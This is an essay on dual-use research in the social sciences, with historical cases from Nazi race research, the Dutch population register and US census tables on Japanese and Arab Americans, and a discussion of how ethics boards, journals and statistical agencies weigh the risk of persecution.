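# Dual-use research in the social and human sciences: how ethics boards and journals treat findings that could enable persecution

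## What the problem is and who decides on publication

The 1940 United States census recorded every resident's race, as earlier censuses had. In early 1942, after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the Census Bureau used the returns to tell the Army how many Japanese Americans lived in each small district of the West Coast. The Army used these counts to plan the removal of more than 100,000 people to inland camps.

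Dual-use research is research that people do for a legitimate purpose but whose results others could use to do harm. A census is an example, because a government could use it to persecute a group even though nobody designed it for that purpose. The problem arises across the social and human sciences, in statistics, anthropology, psychology and human genetics, wherever a study describes a group that a government might turn against. Researchers have little control over what others do with a finding after publication. The damage can also reach members of the group who never took part in the study, which ethicists call group harm.

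### Dual use, research of concern and persecution

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) provides the standard American definitions. It defines dual-use research as legitimate research that yields knowledge, information, technologies or products that people can use for good or harm. Since a great deal of science fits this description, the policy also defines a much smaller class, dual-use research of concern. A project belongs to this class only if it is life-sciences research and if one can reasonably anticipate that others could misapply the results with little or no modification. The misuse must also pose a significant threat to public health and safety, crops, animals, the environment, materiel or national security, a list that does not include persecution.

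The usual reference for persecution is the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court. It defines persecution as "the intentional and severe deprivation of fundamental rights contrary to international law" because of a group's identity (International Criminal Court, 2021). The grounds include politics, race, nationality, ethnicity, culture, religion and gender. To count as a crime against humanity before the Court, persecution must also be connected with another serious act, such as murder, deportation or unlawful imprisonment, and form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. If a scholar publishes a map of a minority's villages, the ethical question is how much the map helps people who commit persecution. Publishing it is not itself persecution in this sense, because the crime lies in intentionally depriving people of their rights.

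Which identities the crime of persecution covers is still disputed. *Queering the Crime of Persecution* (Hathaway and Kiernan, 2026) contrasts this dispute with the settled position of race, religion, ethnicity, nationality, political belief and culture. The statute does not name sexual orientation, so a prosecutor would have to bring it under gender, which the statute ties to "the two sexes, male and female", or under a clause for other grounds universally recognized as impermissible under international law.

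### Why the American rules stop at biology

The US policy grew out of fear of biological weapons. *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences*, a 2017 study by the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory bodies, traced the debate to the anthrax letters of 2001 and to advances in the genetic engineering of pathogens. Federal policies followed in 2012, 2014 and 2017, and the 2024 policy merged them. In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2022), Sam Weiss Evans faulted the policies of the time for covering only pathogens and direct misuse, and so missing other ways biology could do harm.

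In 2024 the U.S. Government counted genomics among the life sciences, but its compulsory oversight covered only work with dangerous pathogens and toxins. It therefore did not cover a study of an ethnic minority's DNA that used blood samples from healthy people.

The 2024 policy never took full effect. On 5 May 2025, a day before its start date, the White House issued an executive order giving its science office 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In its *Implementation Update*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, dropped its own rules for applying the policy. The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), did not arrive until 20 July 2026. It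 bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful, and for life-sciences research in countries or with foreign institutions that officials list as being of concern. It uses the phrase "dual use research of concern" only in the titles of the policies it replaces. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, kept suspect projects on hold until agencies had issued guidance and set up an independent review body. *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from the University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP, gave mid-November 2026 as the planned start and reported the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the ban would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

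The new policy could incidentally affect research on minorities. Its definition of life sciences still includes genomics, so the ban would cover a federally funded DNA study in a country on the list. The ban would apply because of where the scientists worked. The same study would be allowed in a friendly country with adequate oversight, regardless of what its results allowed a government to do to the people sampled. No federal policy of this kind covers sociologists, anthropologists or demographers. German research organisations, by contrast, use a definition of security-relevant research that covers every discipline.

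### Four ways a finding can serve persecution

Findings about groups can help a persecuting government in quite different ways:

- They can show where members of the group live. In the occupied Netherlands, population registers that recorded religion helped German officials find Jews.
- They can sort individuals into or out of the group. A DNA test that separates Uyghurs from Han Chinese lets police assign an ancestry to an unknown sample.
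- They can explain how a community works. An ethnography that records who leads a village and which families support each other can tell an army whom to arrest.
- They can supply a justification. Nazi officials cited theories of hereditary inferiority when they defended compulsory sterilisation.

The differences matter because a remedy for one use may do nothing about another. Publishing coarser tables makes it harder to find people, but it does not stop anyone from quoting a theory of racial inferiority. The uses also differ in how accurate the findings must be. A list of addresses has to be roughly right to be useful to the police, whereas a justification can be false and still serve its purpose. Even a poor sorting test can send people to prison if the officials who rely on it do not care about mistakes. Peer review, which exists to catch errors, therefore protects a group against some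 of these uses much better than against others.

### Added capability

One can imagine a misuse for nearly any finding about people. Evans's essay in Issues in Science and Technology goes further and treats all research as inherently dual-use. If that is right, an editor cannot use the label to decide which papers to hold back. A rule against research with any imaginable misuse would also most restrict work on persecuted minorities, where misuse is easiest to imagine, and would leave the health, poverty and history of those groups unstudied.

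A more useful test is added capability, meaning what a government can do with a publication that it could not do without it. Suppose a demographer publishes a religious minority's share of the population in each province of a country that already prints religion on identity cards. The government learns nothing it can act on. If instead the state keeps no record of religion and the demographer publishes counts by village, the police gain a list of places to search. A reader can imagine persecution in either country, but the publication makes it easier only in the second.

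The U.S. Government included a related filter in its 2024 policy. An outcome counted as "reasonably anticipated" if people with the relevant expertise would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, and the policy excluded outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely. This filter tests probability, while assessing added capability also requires comparing the world with the publication to the world without it. The two tests can give different results. A government may be almost certain to cite a study but gain nothing by it, or be unlikely to notice a dataset that would add a great deal to its capability.

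The comparison is hard to make in practice. Outsiders seldom know what a security service already has on file, and a fact that adds little alone may add much once an analyst combines it with other records. The government that misuses the information may not be in power yet, as with the registers that Dutch officials kept before 1940. The test also fits justification poorly, since a state can make accusations without a scientist. A journal article gives those accusations outside authority, which the state's own propaganda office cannot produce. Even so, asking how much capability a paper adds directs attention to things that people can find out, such as how fine the detail is, whether the data exist elsewhere and how much work it would take to misuse the paper.

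### Who can stop or change a publication

The author decides first, choosing the question, the level of detail and whether to publish at all. An author can drop place names, merge small groups or withhold a result without anyone's permission. But authors often do not see the danger. Evans describes researchers at a US drug company who had built artificial-intelligence models to predict toxicity, and who considered misuse only after an invitation to a security conference. When they changed the models to look for more toxic molecules, they had 40,000 probably lethal ones in under six hours. "The thought had never previously struck us," they wrote. They had worked with neurotoxins and Ebola, which gave them more occasion to think about weapons than a sociologist of migration has had.

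A funder can refuse money or attach conditions, such as a plan for storing sensitive records. In American biology, this is now the strongest means of control. Under the 2026 policy, the U.S. Government can cut off a grant immediately and bar an offender from federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Funders have this power only over people who want their money. The National Academies noted that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, strongly limits the government's power to restrict results it did not fund, but allows it more control over results it did fund. A 1985 presidential directive goes further and exempts "fundamental research" from security oversight unless the government classifies it.

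An ethics board is a committee that reviews research on people before it starts. In the United States it is called an institutional review board, or IRB. It can approve a study, require changes or reject it. Boards concentrate on the consent, safety and privacy of the people taking part. Under federal rules, American boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the findings when they assess risk.

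Journal editors are the first outsiders to see the results themselves. They can reject a paper, ask the authors to remove detail, call in extra reviewers or delay publication while they take advice, but they have no common rule to follow. The National Academies found no shared policy among journals even for dangerous biology, and no regular way for editors to seek advice from government experts. In its 2026 policy, the U.S. Government only suggests that editors "could consider" stricter review for such manuscripts. Some publishers have written their own rules. Springer Nature, for example, has criteria for research that may harm groups. An author rejected by one journal can try another, or post the manuscript on a preprint server, a public site for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed.

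Data archives can handle the records behind an article separately from the article itself, an option that journals often overlook. An archive can admit only approved researchers, hold files back for a set number of years or apply disclosure control, the methods that keep published statistics from revealing facts about individuals. These measures guard against re-identification, the linking of supposedly anonymous data to a named person. They are most useful when the article's conclusions are harmless but the addresses, genomes or interview transcripts behind it are dangerous.

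A journal's last resort is retraction, the formal withdrawal of a published paper. Editors normally retract a paper because its results are unreliable or because its authors broke ethical rules, for instance by working without valid consent. The paper usually stays readable under a retraction notice. Retraction can therefore take away a finding's authority, which makes it harder to use the finding to justify persecution, but a police laboratory that has copied the method can still use it.

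Funders and boards can do the most to prevent harm, but they judge a plan before anyone has seen a result. By the time editors see the results, these may already have circulated at conferences and in drafts. The National Academies concluded that early intervention is more appropriate and probably more effective than intervention at publication, though it acknowledged that a troubling result may appear only once the work is under way. Government statistics can bypass most of these reviewers. In 1942 the Census Bureau produced, archived and published its own tables, and no outside board or editor had a say.

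### The case for open publication

Open publication lets other researchers check results, which matters most when a finding is dangerous. If a company sells police a test that claims to recognise members of a minority, independent scientists need to see its method and data to show that it fails. If these are kept secret, the police can go on using the test and the accused cannot challenge it effectively. A false claim about a group's intelligence or criminality likewise does more damage when it circulates privately among officials than when it is published and critics can refute it.

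The group's own defenders also need the findings. Tables showing where a minority lives help its lawyers contest electoral boundaries and its doctors decide where to open a clinic. The National Academies made a similar argument about biology, that open findings can warn the communities at risk and give others a basis for countermeasures. The parallel is imperfect because nothing protects a village against an army the way a vaccine protects people against a pathogen. But a minority that learns what a government can do may still have time to move its records, go to court or seek help abroad.

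Perhaps the strongest argument for publication is that research can expose abuses. Governments that persecute a group have good reason to want research on it hidden, and any general power to suppress sensitive findings about groups would help them. Researchers outside China used the government's own published statistics to document the steep fall in births in Uyghur areas of Xinjiang after 2017. A strict rule against publishing population data on vulnerable minorities would have hidden that fall. Historians used open archives to reconstruct the Census Bureau's part in the wartime removal of Japanese Americans, which they could not have done if the records had been closed.

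Withholding research can also harm a persecuted minority more than it hinders the government. A state with informers, registries and a police laboratory can often get what it wants without reading journals, while the minority, its lawyers and foreign reporters depend on what is public. If publication would give the government no new capability, withholding the research only deprives the group of information it could use. This argument is much weaker when the data are new, detailed and about people whom a government is already hunting. A few qualified people can check such data if an archive gives them access to the files, so details such as village names need not be published.

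## Race research and population registers under Nazi rule

To persecute Sinti, Roma and Jews, Nazi officials had to know who belonged to each group and where they lived. In Germany, a team of researchers spent years compiling this information about Sinti and Roma, the country's Romani people. In the Netherlands, municipalities already kept a record of every resident when the occupiers arrived in 1940, and these records contained much of what the occupiers wanted to know about Jews.

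### Ritter's research unit

Robert Ritter, a child psychiatrist at the University of Tübingen, believed that people inherit criminality. He tried to prove it by tracing families back ten generations, to vagabonds and robbers. He failed, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Robert Ritter*, but the regime welcomed his conclusion that some people were born criminals and should not have children. In 1936 the Reich Health Office put him in charge of a new research unit for "racial hygiene", the German term for eugenics.

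Ritter never joined the Nazi Party, and he had ordinary academic backing. Germany's main research funder, the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft (DFG), supported him from 1935 until the end of the war, according to *‚Zigeunerforschung’, ‚Kriminalbiologie’ und Zwangssterilisierungen von ‚Zigeunern’ an der Universität Tübingen* by the Arbeitskreis Universität Tübingen im Nationalsozialismus, a group of scholars who investigated the university's past.

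The unit set out to identify every Romani person in Germany, about 30,000 people in the 1930s. Its staff visited the camps where the authorities had begun to confine Romani families. They questioned people about their relatives, measured them and took blood samples, offering small bribes to some and threatening others with arrest or a concentration camp. They then built family trees from the answers and from birth, marriage and criminal records. In December 1938 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS and the police, made the examinations compulsory. By the end of the war the unit had written about 24,000 assessments, according to the Documentation and Cultural Centre of German Sinti and Roma's *A comprehensive assessment*.

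The assessments classified people as "Gypsies" or as "Gypsies of mixed blood". Ritter put the vast majority in the mixed group and wanted them sterilised. He proposed a reservation for the rest, where scientists could continue studying them. In practice, the authorities usually treated both groups alike.

The police had pursued Romani people as suspected criminals long before Ritter. His family trees let them identify people by ancestry instead, so they could also target those with no police record. The Reich Main Security Office, which controlled the police, relied on his certificates to decide who was a "Gypsy", according to the German history-teaching website Lernen aus der Geschichte. In May 1940 the police began deporting whole families to occupied Poland. One surviving assessment signed by Ritter is marked "Evak.", short for "evacuated", which meant deported. After a decree of December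 1942, the police sent most of the remaining Sinti and Roma to Auschwitz.

The police planned to sterilise the few Romani people they spared, such as soldiers and people married to non-Romani Germans. Historians estimate that doctors sterilised between 2,000 and 2,500 people under this plan from 1943 to 1945. In May 1944, for example, the police in Kempten ordered Paul and Luise K., a couple doing forced labour in the arms industry, to report to Tübingen. Surgeons at the university hospital sterilised both within days. Ritter had repeatedly called for such operations, but the Arbeitskreis found that the police planned them without his unit. The police also bypassed the special courts that normally ruled on sterilisation.

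Ritter's deputy, Eva Justin, used Sinti children as test subjects for a doctorate at the University of Berlin. Under a 1938 order, officials had gathered Sinti children in care from across Württemberg in one Catholic home, St. Josefspflege in Mulfingen. Her thesis, *Lebensschicksale artfremd erzogener Zigeunerkinder und ihrer Nachkommen* (1943), dealt with "Gypsy" children raised outside their communities and covered many people besides those in the home. Her examiners were the anthropologist Eugen Fischer, the ethnologist Richard Thurnwald and Ritter himself. She received her degree in November 1943.

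Six months later, on 9 May 1944, the authorities deported 39 of the children to Auschwitz, according to the home's own account, *Erziehung nach Auschwitz*. They murdered 35 of the children there. Failing the thesis would probably not have saved them, since officials had already registered the children and put them in one place. But a funder, a university and three examiners could each have objected to this kind of research, and all of them supported it.

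### The Dutch population register

In 1938 H. W. Methorst, the head of the Dutch national statistical office, described a new population register that would follow each person "from cradle to grave". He expected it to simplify local government and help social research. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) traced how the register was later used. Seltzer, a statistician, and Anderson, a historian, had also studied the US Census Bureau's part in the removal of Japanese Americans.

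Methorst's successor as head of population registration, Jacob Lentz, refined the system and adapted it for the occupiers. In January 1941 Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who ran the occupation, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Almost everyone complied. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that 160,820 people registered, of whom the Nazis counted 140,001 as Jews.

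Municipal clerks copied the details onto each person's card in the population register. They also added a tab marked "J" for Jews or "B" for people of mixed descent, as the Anne Frank House's *All Jews need to register* describes. The forms then went to Lentz's inspectorate in The Hague, which compiled a separate card index of Jews and gave a copy to the German office that selected people for deportation. This took months, so the German security police ordered municipalities to hand over their own lists of Jewish residents. Lentz also designed an identity card with a photograph and a fingerprint, which everyone aged 15 or over had to have from April 1941. Officials later stamped a large "J" on the cards of Jews.

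The old register recorded religion, but the Nazis defined Jews by their grandparents, so they needed the new registration as well to compile a list. The existing system gave them a current address for every resident and an office in every town that already kept such records up to date.

In Amsterdam, officials also turned the records into a map. In January 1941 Hans Böhmcker, the German representative in the city, demanded an inventory of where Jews lived. Twenty officials produced a first overview within ten days, according to Design Museum Den Bosch's *Each dot = ten Jews*. By May the city had a map with one dot for every ten Jewish residents. The map contained no names, so a rule that protected only personal records would have allowed it. Seltzer and Anderson call such material mesodata, meaning statistics for areas so small that they can guide operations on the ground. The occupiers could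 use the map to find the streets where Jews lived and the register to find the residents' names.

### Whether the records explain the death rate

About 73 per cent of Dutch Jews died, compared with 40 per cent of Jews in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. Seltzer and Anderson argue that the registration system and identity cards played an important role in the arrests. They add that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands, from Germany and elsewhere, died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and suggest this was because the refugees had avoided registration. The Dutch historian J. C. H. Blom also gave great weight to the nearly complete registration and to identity cards that were hard to forge.

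Croes and Peter Tammes tested explanations of this kind by comparing places within the Netherlands. They calculated survival rates for 306 municipalities by checking the lists of Jews that municipalities had drawn up for the Germans against a memorial book of the dead. In Amsterdam 25 per cent of Jews survived, in Enschede 52 per cent, and in the small northern town of Winschoten 12 per cent. Since officials had registered Jews in the same way everywhere, registration could not account for these differences.

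The figures also weaken the argument about refugees. Outside Amsterdam, German Jews were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews. In Amsterdam they survived more often, but some held posts on the Jewish Council, a body set up on German orders, and may have delayed the deportation of other German Jews. As far as historians know, hardly anyone refused to register.

Registration was the same in every Dutch town, so it cannot explain why survival rates differed between towns, but it could still have raised the death rate in all of them compared with Belgium. Croes's further conclusion, that registration cannot explain the low survival rate of the country as a whole, therefore does not follow. The figures do refute the idea that registration made a person's death certain.

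Croes's own explanation is the hunt for Jews in hiding. He estimates that the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of them in the Netherlands and at most 8,240 in Belgium, where about as many had hidden. Survival was also lower in towns where more of the local policemen were pro-German. The pattern was less consistent across German police districts, where Jews under the most violent bureau were less likely to survive than those under moderately violent bureaus, but not significantly less likely than those under the least violent.

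In *The Netherlands*, Griffioen and Zeller think the figure of 12,000 is too high because it probably includes people punished for other offences, such as breaking the curfew. They put more weight on who controlled the deportations and when people could hide. In the Netherlands, the German police were almost entirely in charge and relied on deception, issuing tens of thousands of temporary exemptions and then cancelling them one by one. In Belgium, the German police carried out violent raids, which drove the remaining Jews into hiding at once. Dutch networks for hiding people developed only after the strikes of April and May 1943, when the police had already deported most of the country's Jews.

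Deportations from France depended heavily on politics. French police arrested two-thirds of the Jews deported from the country, compared with a quarter for the Dutch police and a sixth for the Belgian police. But from October 1942 the French government refused to continue mass arrests, partly because of protests from the churches, and deportations stopped for long periods.

Historians also disagree about the role of geography. Blom thought it was harder for Jews to hide or escape in the Netherlands because the country was crowded, had few forests and lay between Germany, occupied Belgium and the sea. Griffioen and Zeller object that 200,000 to 300,000 Dutch men later hid in the same landscape to avoid forced labour. Croes replies that better terrain might still have saved Jews who could find no refuge.

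Nobody can calculate how many deaths the register caused, because the three countries differed in so many ways. It very probably made arrests faster and easier, especially of people still living at their registered addresses. But poor records did not guarantee safety. Belgium's registration was less efficient than the Dutch system, yet only 35 per cent of the Jews in Antwerp survived, compared with 63 per cent in Brussels.

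### Why only the register was dual-use

Ritter's unit had no legitimate purpose, so its work was not dual-use. It classified people by race so that the state could decide whom to confine and sterilise. Ritter regarded this as a service to public health, and the DFG funded it as science. But the benefit he promised consisted largely of preventing Romani people from having children, which was itself the harm. A reviewer could have condemned the project on its purpose alone.

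Methorst's register would have passed that test. To see the danger, a reviewer in 1938 would have had to ask who might later control the cards and whether local government needed to know each person's religion. The danger was foreseeable to some extent, because Germany had been persecuting its Jews since 1933. But the Netherlands was a neutral democracy that had stayed out of the First World War, and its officials had reason to expect to keep control of their files.

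Until the occupation, the register was dual-use, a general system that others might abuse. The separate index of Jews that Lentz compiled in 1941 was a tool for persecution, whatever his motives. Seltzer and Anderson attribute his conduct mainly to professional zeal and bureaucratic opportunism, and less to ideology.

### The researchers and their files after 1945

Ritter presented himself to the occupation authorities as a non-political doctor, and in 1946 they cleared him to return to work. The next year he became head of youth psychiatry in Frankfurt. He found Justin a job there as a child psychologist, according to the Documentation Centre's *Perpetrators from the field of ‘racial research’*. Romani survivors filed complaints, and Frankfurt opened an investigation in 1950, but a prosecutor suggested that nobody should believe the statements of "Gypsies", and the case collapsed. Ritter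 died in 1951 and Justin in 1966. A Dutch court did sentence Lentz to three years in prison.

Ritter's data remained in use in ordinary science after the war. Sophie Ehrhardt, an anthropologist in his unit, had examined nearly 1,000 people in East Prussia, some of whom the police brought to her by force. She later taught at Tübingen, and from the mid-1950s she openly used data from the Nazi period in journal articles. The DFG funded her research on "Gypsies" from 1966 to 1970. The Arbeitskreis could not establish whether the DFG's reviewers knew where the material came from. In 1968 the new director of her institute banned further use of the material, but she published an article on "Gypsy skulls" in the journal *Homo* the next year and was still working with the data in the 1980s. In 1981 Sinti activists occupied the Tübingen university archive, which then held part of the collection, and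 the files went to Germany's Federal Archives.

The Dutch government destroyed the wartime registration forms, and in 1946 it told municipalities to send in the cards marked "J" for destruction. But many towns had kept copies of the lists they made for the Germans, and Croes and Tammes could measure survival only because those copies still existed.

The Dutch authorities also removed religion from both the census and the population register. Seltzer and Anderson call this the ultimate safeguard, because no one can misuse information that was never collected. But they note that in the United States and Britain, advocates for some minorities have wanted more detailed records.

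### What the Nuremberg Code left out

The Nuremberg Code, the best-known set of research rules to come out of the Nazi period, covers medical experiments on people but does not deal with race research or population registers. In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg tried 23 people, most of them doctors, for crimes that included deadly experiments on prisoners, and convicted 16. Their judgment listed the Code's ten conditions for medical experiments on people. The first is the subject's voluntary consent. Others require the experimenter to avoid unnecessary suffering, limit the risk and stop if the subject is likely to be injured or killed.

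The judges wrote the Nuremberg Code to distinguish permissible experiments from crimes against the people experimented on, not to rule on what others might do with the results. One condition concerns the findings, but it requires only that they be expected to benefit society and does not cover people they might harm. The consent rule comes closer because it requires the experimenter to tell subjects about possible effects on their "health or person", which one could stretch to include arrest or deportation. Even then, it would protect only those who took part, not the relatives whom Ritter's staff added to a family tree without meeting them.

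The Nuremberg Code did not cover the Dutch population register, because filling in a registration card is not an experiment. Ritter's threats and forced examinations violated the Code's principle of consent. But he could have drawn many of the same family trees without breaking any of its ten conditions if he had worked only from parish books and police files, without questioning or examining anyone.

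## US census tables on Japanese Americans and Arab Americans

The United States had no population register like the one in the Netherlands. A 1929 act let the Census Bureau use census answers only for statistics, allowed only its sworn employees to see individual returns, and prohibited any use of the information "to the detriment" of the people it described. In 1942 the bureau nevertheless helped the Army remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast, although as far as historians know, it did not hand over the name of anyone who lived there.

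### Block counts for the Army

The Census Bureau published its first special tables on people of Japanese ancestry two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, using answers to the race question in the 1940 census. *After Pearl Harbor*, a 2000 paper by Seltzer and Anderson, reconstructs what followed. In January 1942 the bureau gave the military a count of Japanese Americans in each census tract, an area about the size of a neighbourhood. It also supplied maps showing how many lived on each city block. In late February it sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior statisticians, to San Francisco to help with the removal of Japanese Americans.

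Seltzer and Anderson at first focused on Dedrick. They corrected this focus in a 2006 article in the *Journal of Official Statistics*, which showed that the Census Bureau's director, J. C. Capt, had set the policy. In March 1942 Capt sent Dedrick a telegram telling him to act "without being hampered by old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices".

Under its previous director, William Lane Austin, the Census Bureau had repeatedly refused to give the FBI information about people under investigation, including a Japanese American. In late 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence drafted a bill to give them access to individual census returns. Austin opposed it, and the government dropped it early in 1940, partly for fear that people would stop answering the census. Austin was forced to retire in 1941, and within days his successor, Capt, took up a similar bill, which stalled in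 the House of Representatives. Capt then proposed an executive order, and when that failed he arranged an amendment to the Second War Powers Act, which became law in late March 1942. The amendment let the Commerce Secretary, who oversees the bureau, give individual returns to other agencies for use in the war.

The block counts had not needed such a change, because the 1929 act banned only publications that identified a particular person or business. The clause about detriment was harder to circumvent. According to Seltzer and Anderson, there was general agreement by 2001 that the tables and Dedrick's posting had broken the spirit of the confidentiality laws, if not the letter.

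Refusing to supply the tables would probably not have stopped the removal, which President Roosevelt authorised and the courts upheld, but it would have made the Army's planning slower and less exact. A refusal might also have strengthened the officials who doubted the policy. J. Edgar Hoover, head of the FBI, thought nobody had made the security case for mass removal, and a naval intelligence officer who had studied the community saw no need for it.

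The removal had lasting effects on the places the tables described. In *Shutting Down Japantown*, Saavedra and Twinam (2025) estimate that internment cut the Japanese American population of census districts in the exclusion zone by 25 to 50 per cent from its 1940 level.

### Names for the Secret Service

The only documented release of Japanese Americans' names came more than a year later. On 4 August 1943, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. The request was for the Secret Service, which guards the president and was then part of the Treasury. The bureau complied within seven days. Its list had 79 names, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007).

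Seltzer and Anderson presented the discovery in March 2007 in *Census Confidentiality under the Second War Powers Act*, and Scientific American's *Confirmed* described the documents. The official reason for the request was a threat to Roosevelt. A man of Japanese ancestry had allegedly told another passenger on a train to the Manzanar camp in California that they should have the "guts" to kill the president. But this had happened 17 months before the request, and the man had since been in hospital with schizophrenia.

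The Second War Powers Act made the release legal. Congress restored the confidentiality of individual returns in 1947. In 2007 Seltzer and Anderson still did not know whether the Secret Service had watched anyone on the list. Seltzer took the bureau's quick reply as a sign of "a well-established path" for such requests, but that is weak evidence, and the files contained no record of a similar release for Japanese Americans elsewhere. They contained five later requests from the FBI and other agencies, none of which concerned Japanese Americans.

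### The bureau's changing account

For decades the Census Bureau acknowledged that it had supplied neighbourhood counts but denied that it had given out names. In March 2000 its director, Kenneth Prewitt, apologised for its part in the 1942 removal of Japanese Americans. In *Statistics in the National Interest*, Prewitt explains that he apologised against the advice of senior staff, mainly to protect that year's census. Conservative talk-show hosts were citing the removal in a campaign against the longer census form, and minority organisations feared that their members would not reply.

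The apology covered only the counts. In 2006 Habermann, a former deputy director of the bureau, wrote that a search of Army and other records had found no evidence that the bureau broke the law by disclosing identities in 1942. Trewin (2006), a former head of Australia's statistical office, was glad to see the story that the bureau had released names exposed as a "myth". Anderson and Seltzer thought the question was still open. The next year they found the memos about the Washington list in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk; the bureau had no record of the release.

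Habermann's statement remained true in a narrow sense, because the release took place in 1943 and was legal by then. The bureau's broader claim that it had never given out names was false. Prewitt called the new evidence convincing and said he would have worded his apology differently if he had known about it.

### Tables on Arab Americans

The Census Bureau prepared one table for the customs service in August 2002 and another in December 2003, after the service had become part of the new Department of Homeland Security. EPIC's *Freedom of Information Documents on the Census* describes both. The first listed cities of at least 10,000 people in which 1,000 or more had reported Arab ancestry. The second ran to more than a thousand pages and gave figures by ZIP code for Egyptians, Iraqis, Jordanians, Lebanese, Moroccans, Palestinians and Syrians, with two further categories for other Arabs.

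EPIC, a privacy organisation in Washington, obtained the tables in July 2004 through a freedom of information request, and the *New York Times* reported them. The released emails showed that the bureau did not ask what the second table was for until April 2004, four months after sending it. A customs official replied that the agency wanted it to choose languages for airport signs about declaring currency.

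Few critics believed that the figures were needed for Arabic signs in airports. El-Badry and Swanson (2007), in *Providing census tabulations to government security agencies in the United States*, asked why anyone would need figures by ZIP code, or for cities without airports, to put up such signs. They added that 98 per cent of Arab Americans spoke fluent English. The signs might still have helped foreign visitors, but figures on American residents were the wrong data for that purpose. Anderson and Seltzer called the explanation "patently absurd", though they too described the real purpose as unknown.

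The bureau said in its defence that it had broken no law and revealed nothing about any individual. The figures were already on its website, and its director, Louis Kincannon, said a junior customs employee had asked for help only after failing to extract them. The Taipei Times (2004), in a reprint of the *New York Times* story, reported that Habermann called such cooperation standard practice. Privacy International's *US census data on Arab-Americans given to Department of Homeland Security* quotes his argument that the bureau had "not been given the authority to determine which organization gets which information".

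If Kincannon was right, the tables saved an official some work but added little to what the government could do. A ZIP code area usually contains thousands of people, which makes it far less useful for finding anyone than the block maps of 1942. The damage was to public trust in the census. El-Badry, a demographer, represented Arab Americans on the committee that advised the government on the census, and had spent years telling people that their answers were safe. She learned of the tables on the same day as the press. More than 40 organisations complained, many warning that people would stop taking part in the census.

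Within weeks the bureau adopted a new rule, described in American City & County's *Census Bureau Adopts Policy On Sensitive Data Release*. A senior official now had to approve any special table for a police or intelligence agency if it concerned a "sensitive population". The term included small minority groups, non-citizens, prisoners, children and people who spoke little English. Previously, staff reviewed special tables only when the customer paid for them, and government agencies usually did not pay. In March 2005 the bureau also appointed its first chief privacy officer, as the advisory committee had recommended.

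The bureau's rule only required approval for such help to the police, although El-Badry and Swanson describe the bureau as having announced an end to it. The bureau later dropped the rule, and Habermann gave three reasons: the bureau had no authority to refuse a table because it was sensitive, its staff could not devise defensible criteria for doing so, and it was unclear whether a statistical agency should decide who receives figures that identify nobody. Instead, the bureau began to publish the subject of each special table and the name of whoever had asked for it. It still tells customers on its *Custom Tabulations* page that it will make their identity public. This publicity may deter an agency that would be embarrassed by its request, but it would not have deterred the Army in 1942, which removed people openly.

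### How a table without names narrows a search

Both episodes involved statistics that contained no names, but such statistics can still make it easier to find members of a minority. Suppose a district has 40 blocks of 100 households each, and 200 of its 4,000 households belong to a minority. Of those 200, 180 live in three blocks. Without a table, police looking for the minority would have to visit all 4,000 homes, and one visit in 20 would succeed. With a count for each block, they could visit only the 300 homes in those three blocks, and three visits in five would succeed. They would miss 20 households but make 3,700 fewer visits.

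In LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*, Prewitt likewise said that the 1942 counts "revealed no one's individual identity", but that the Army learned from them which blocks to go to.

The usual methods of disclosure control do little about this, because they are designed to protect individuals. A common one is suppression, which leaves out small counts. If a table shows a single minority household on a block, a neighbour may be able to work out which one it is and learn whatever else the table contains about it. Suppose the bureau therefore blanks out every count below five. The other 37 blocks have only 20 minority households between them, so most or all of their figures disappear. The three large counts, of about 60 each, remain and are all the police need, and the blanks also help them by showing which blocks to skip.

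Adding noise, or small random changes, to the figures has the same weakness. A block with 60 minority households might appear in the table with 57 or 63, and the police would still choose it. The first Arab American table shows the problem in practice. The bureau listed only cities with at least 1,000 Arab Americans, which left out the small communities, whose members would have been easiest to identify individually, and kept the large ones.

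Publishing counts only for larger areas helps. If the bureau merged the blocks into four areas of ten, and the three blocks fell in the same area, the police would have to search 1,000 homes to find the same 180 households. If it published only a total for the district, they would have to search all 4,000. But larger areas protect the minority only if it is not concentrated at that scale too. A total for a whole town is enough to guide a search if nearly everyone in the town belongs to the group.

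### Rules for sensitive tables

The main international standard for government statistics is the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted in 1994. The sixth principle requires agencies to keep data on individuals strictly confidential and use them only for statistical purposes. Giving the Secret Service a list of names is clearly incompatible with this principle. But an agency that gave an army block counts could claim to have complied, because a block count is not data on an individual. Another principle allows agencies to comment publicly when others misuse their statistics, but does not oblige them to prevent the misuse. The first principle calls for agencies to make useful statistics available impartially, which if anything is a reason not to refuse a particular user.

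Statisticians disagreed in 2006 about whether to go further. Prewitt thought a statistical agency could not withhold figures on the grounds that they might harm a group. He argued that almost any policy based on statistics helps some groups at the expense of others, so an agency that tried to avoid all such harm would publish less and less. Anderson and Seltzer accepted this for decisions such as how to divide public money, but they regarded using counts to find members of an ethnic group as closer to surveillance than to statistics. They also thought the bureau could develop criteria for risky tables, starting with their own category of small-area mesodata. They wrote that "targeting" might be difficult to define, but that statisticians routinely defined other difficult terms, such as "urban" and "employed".

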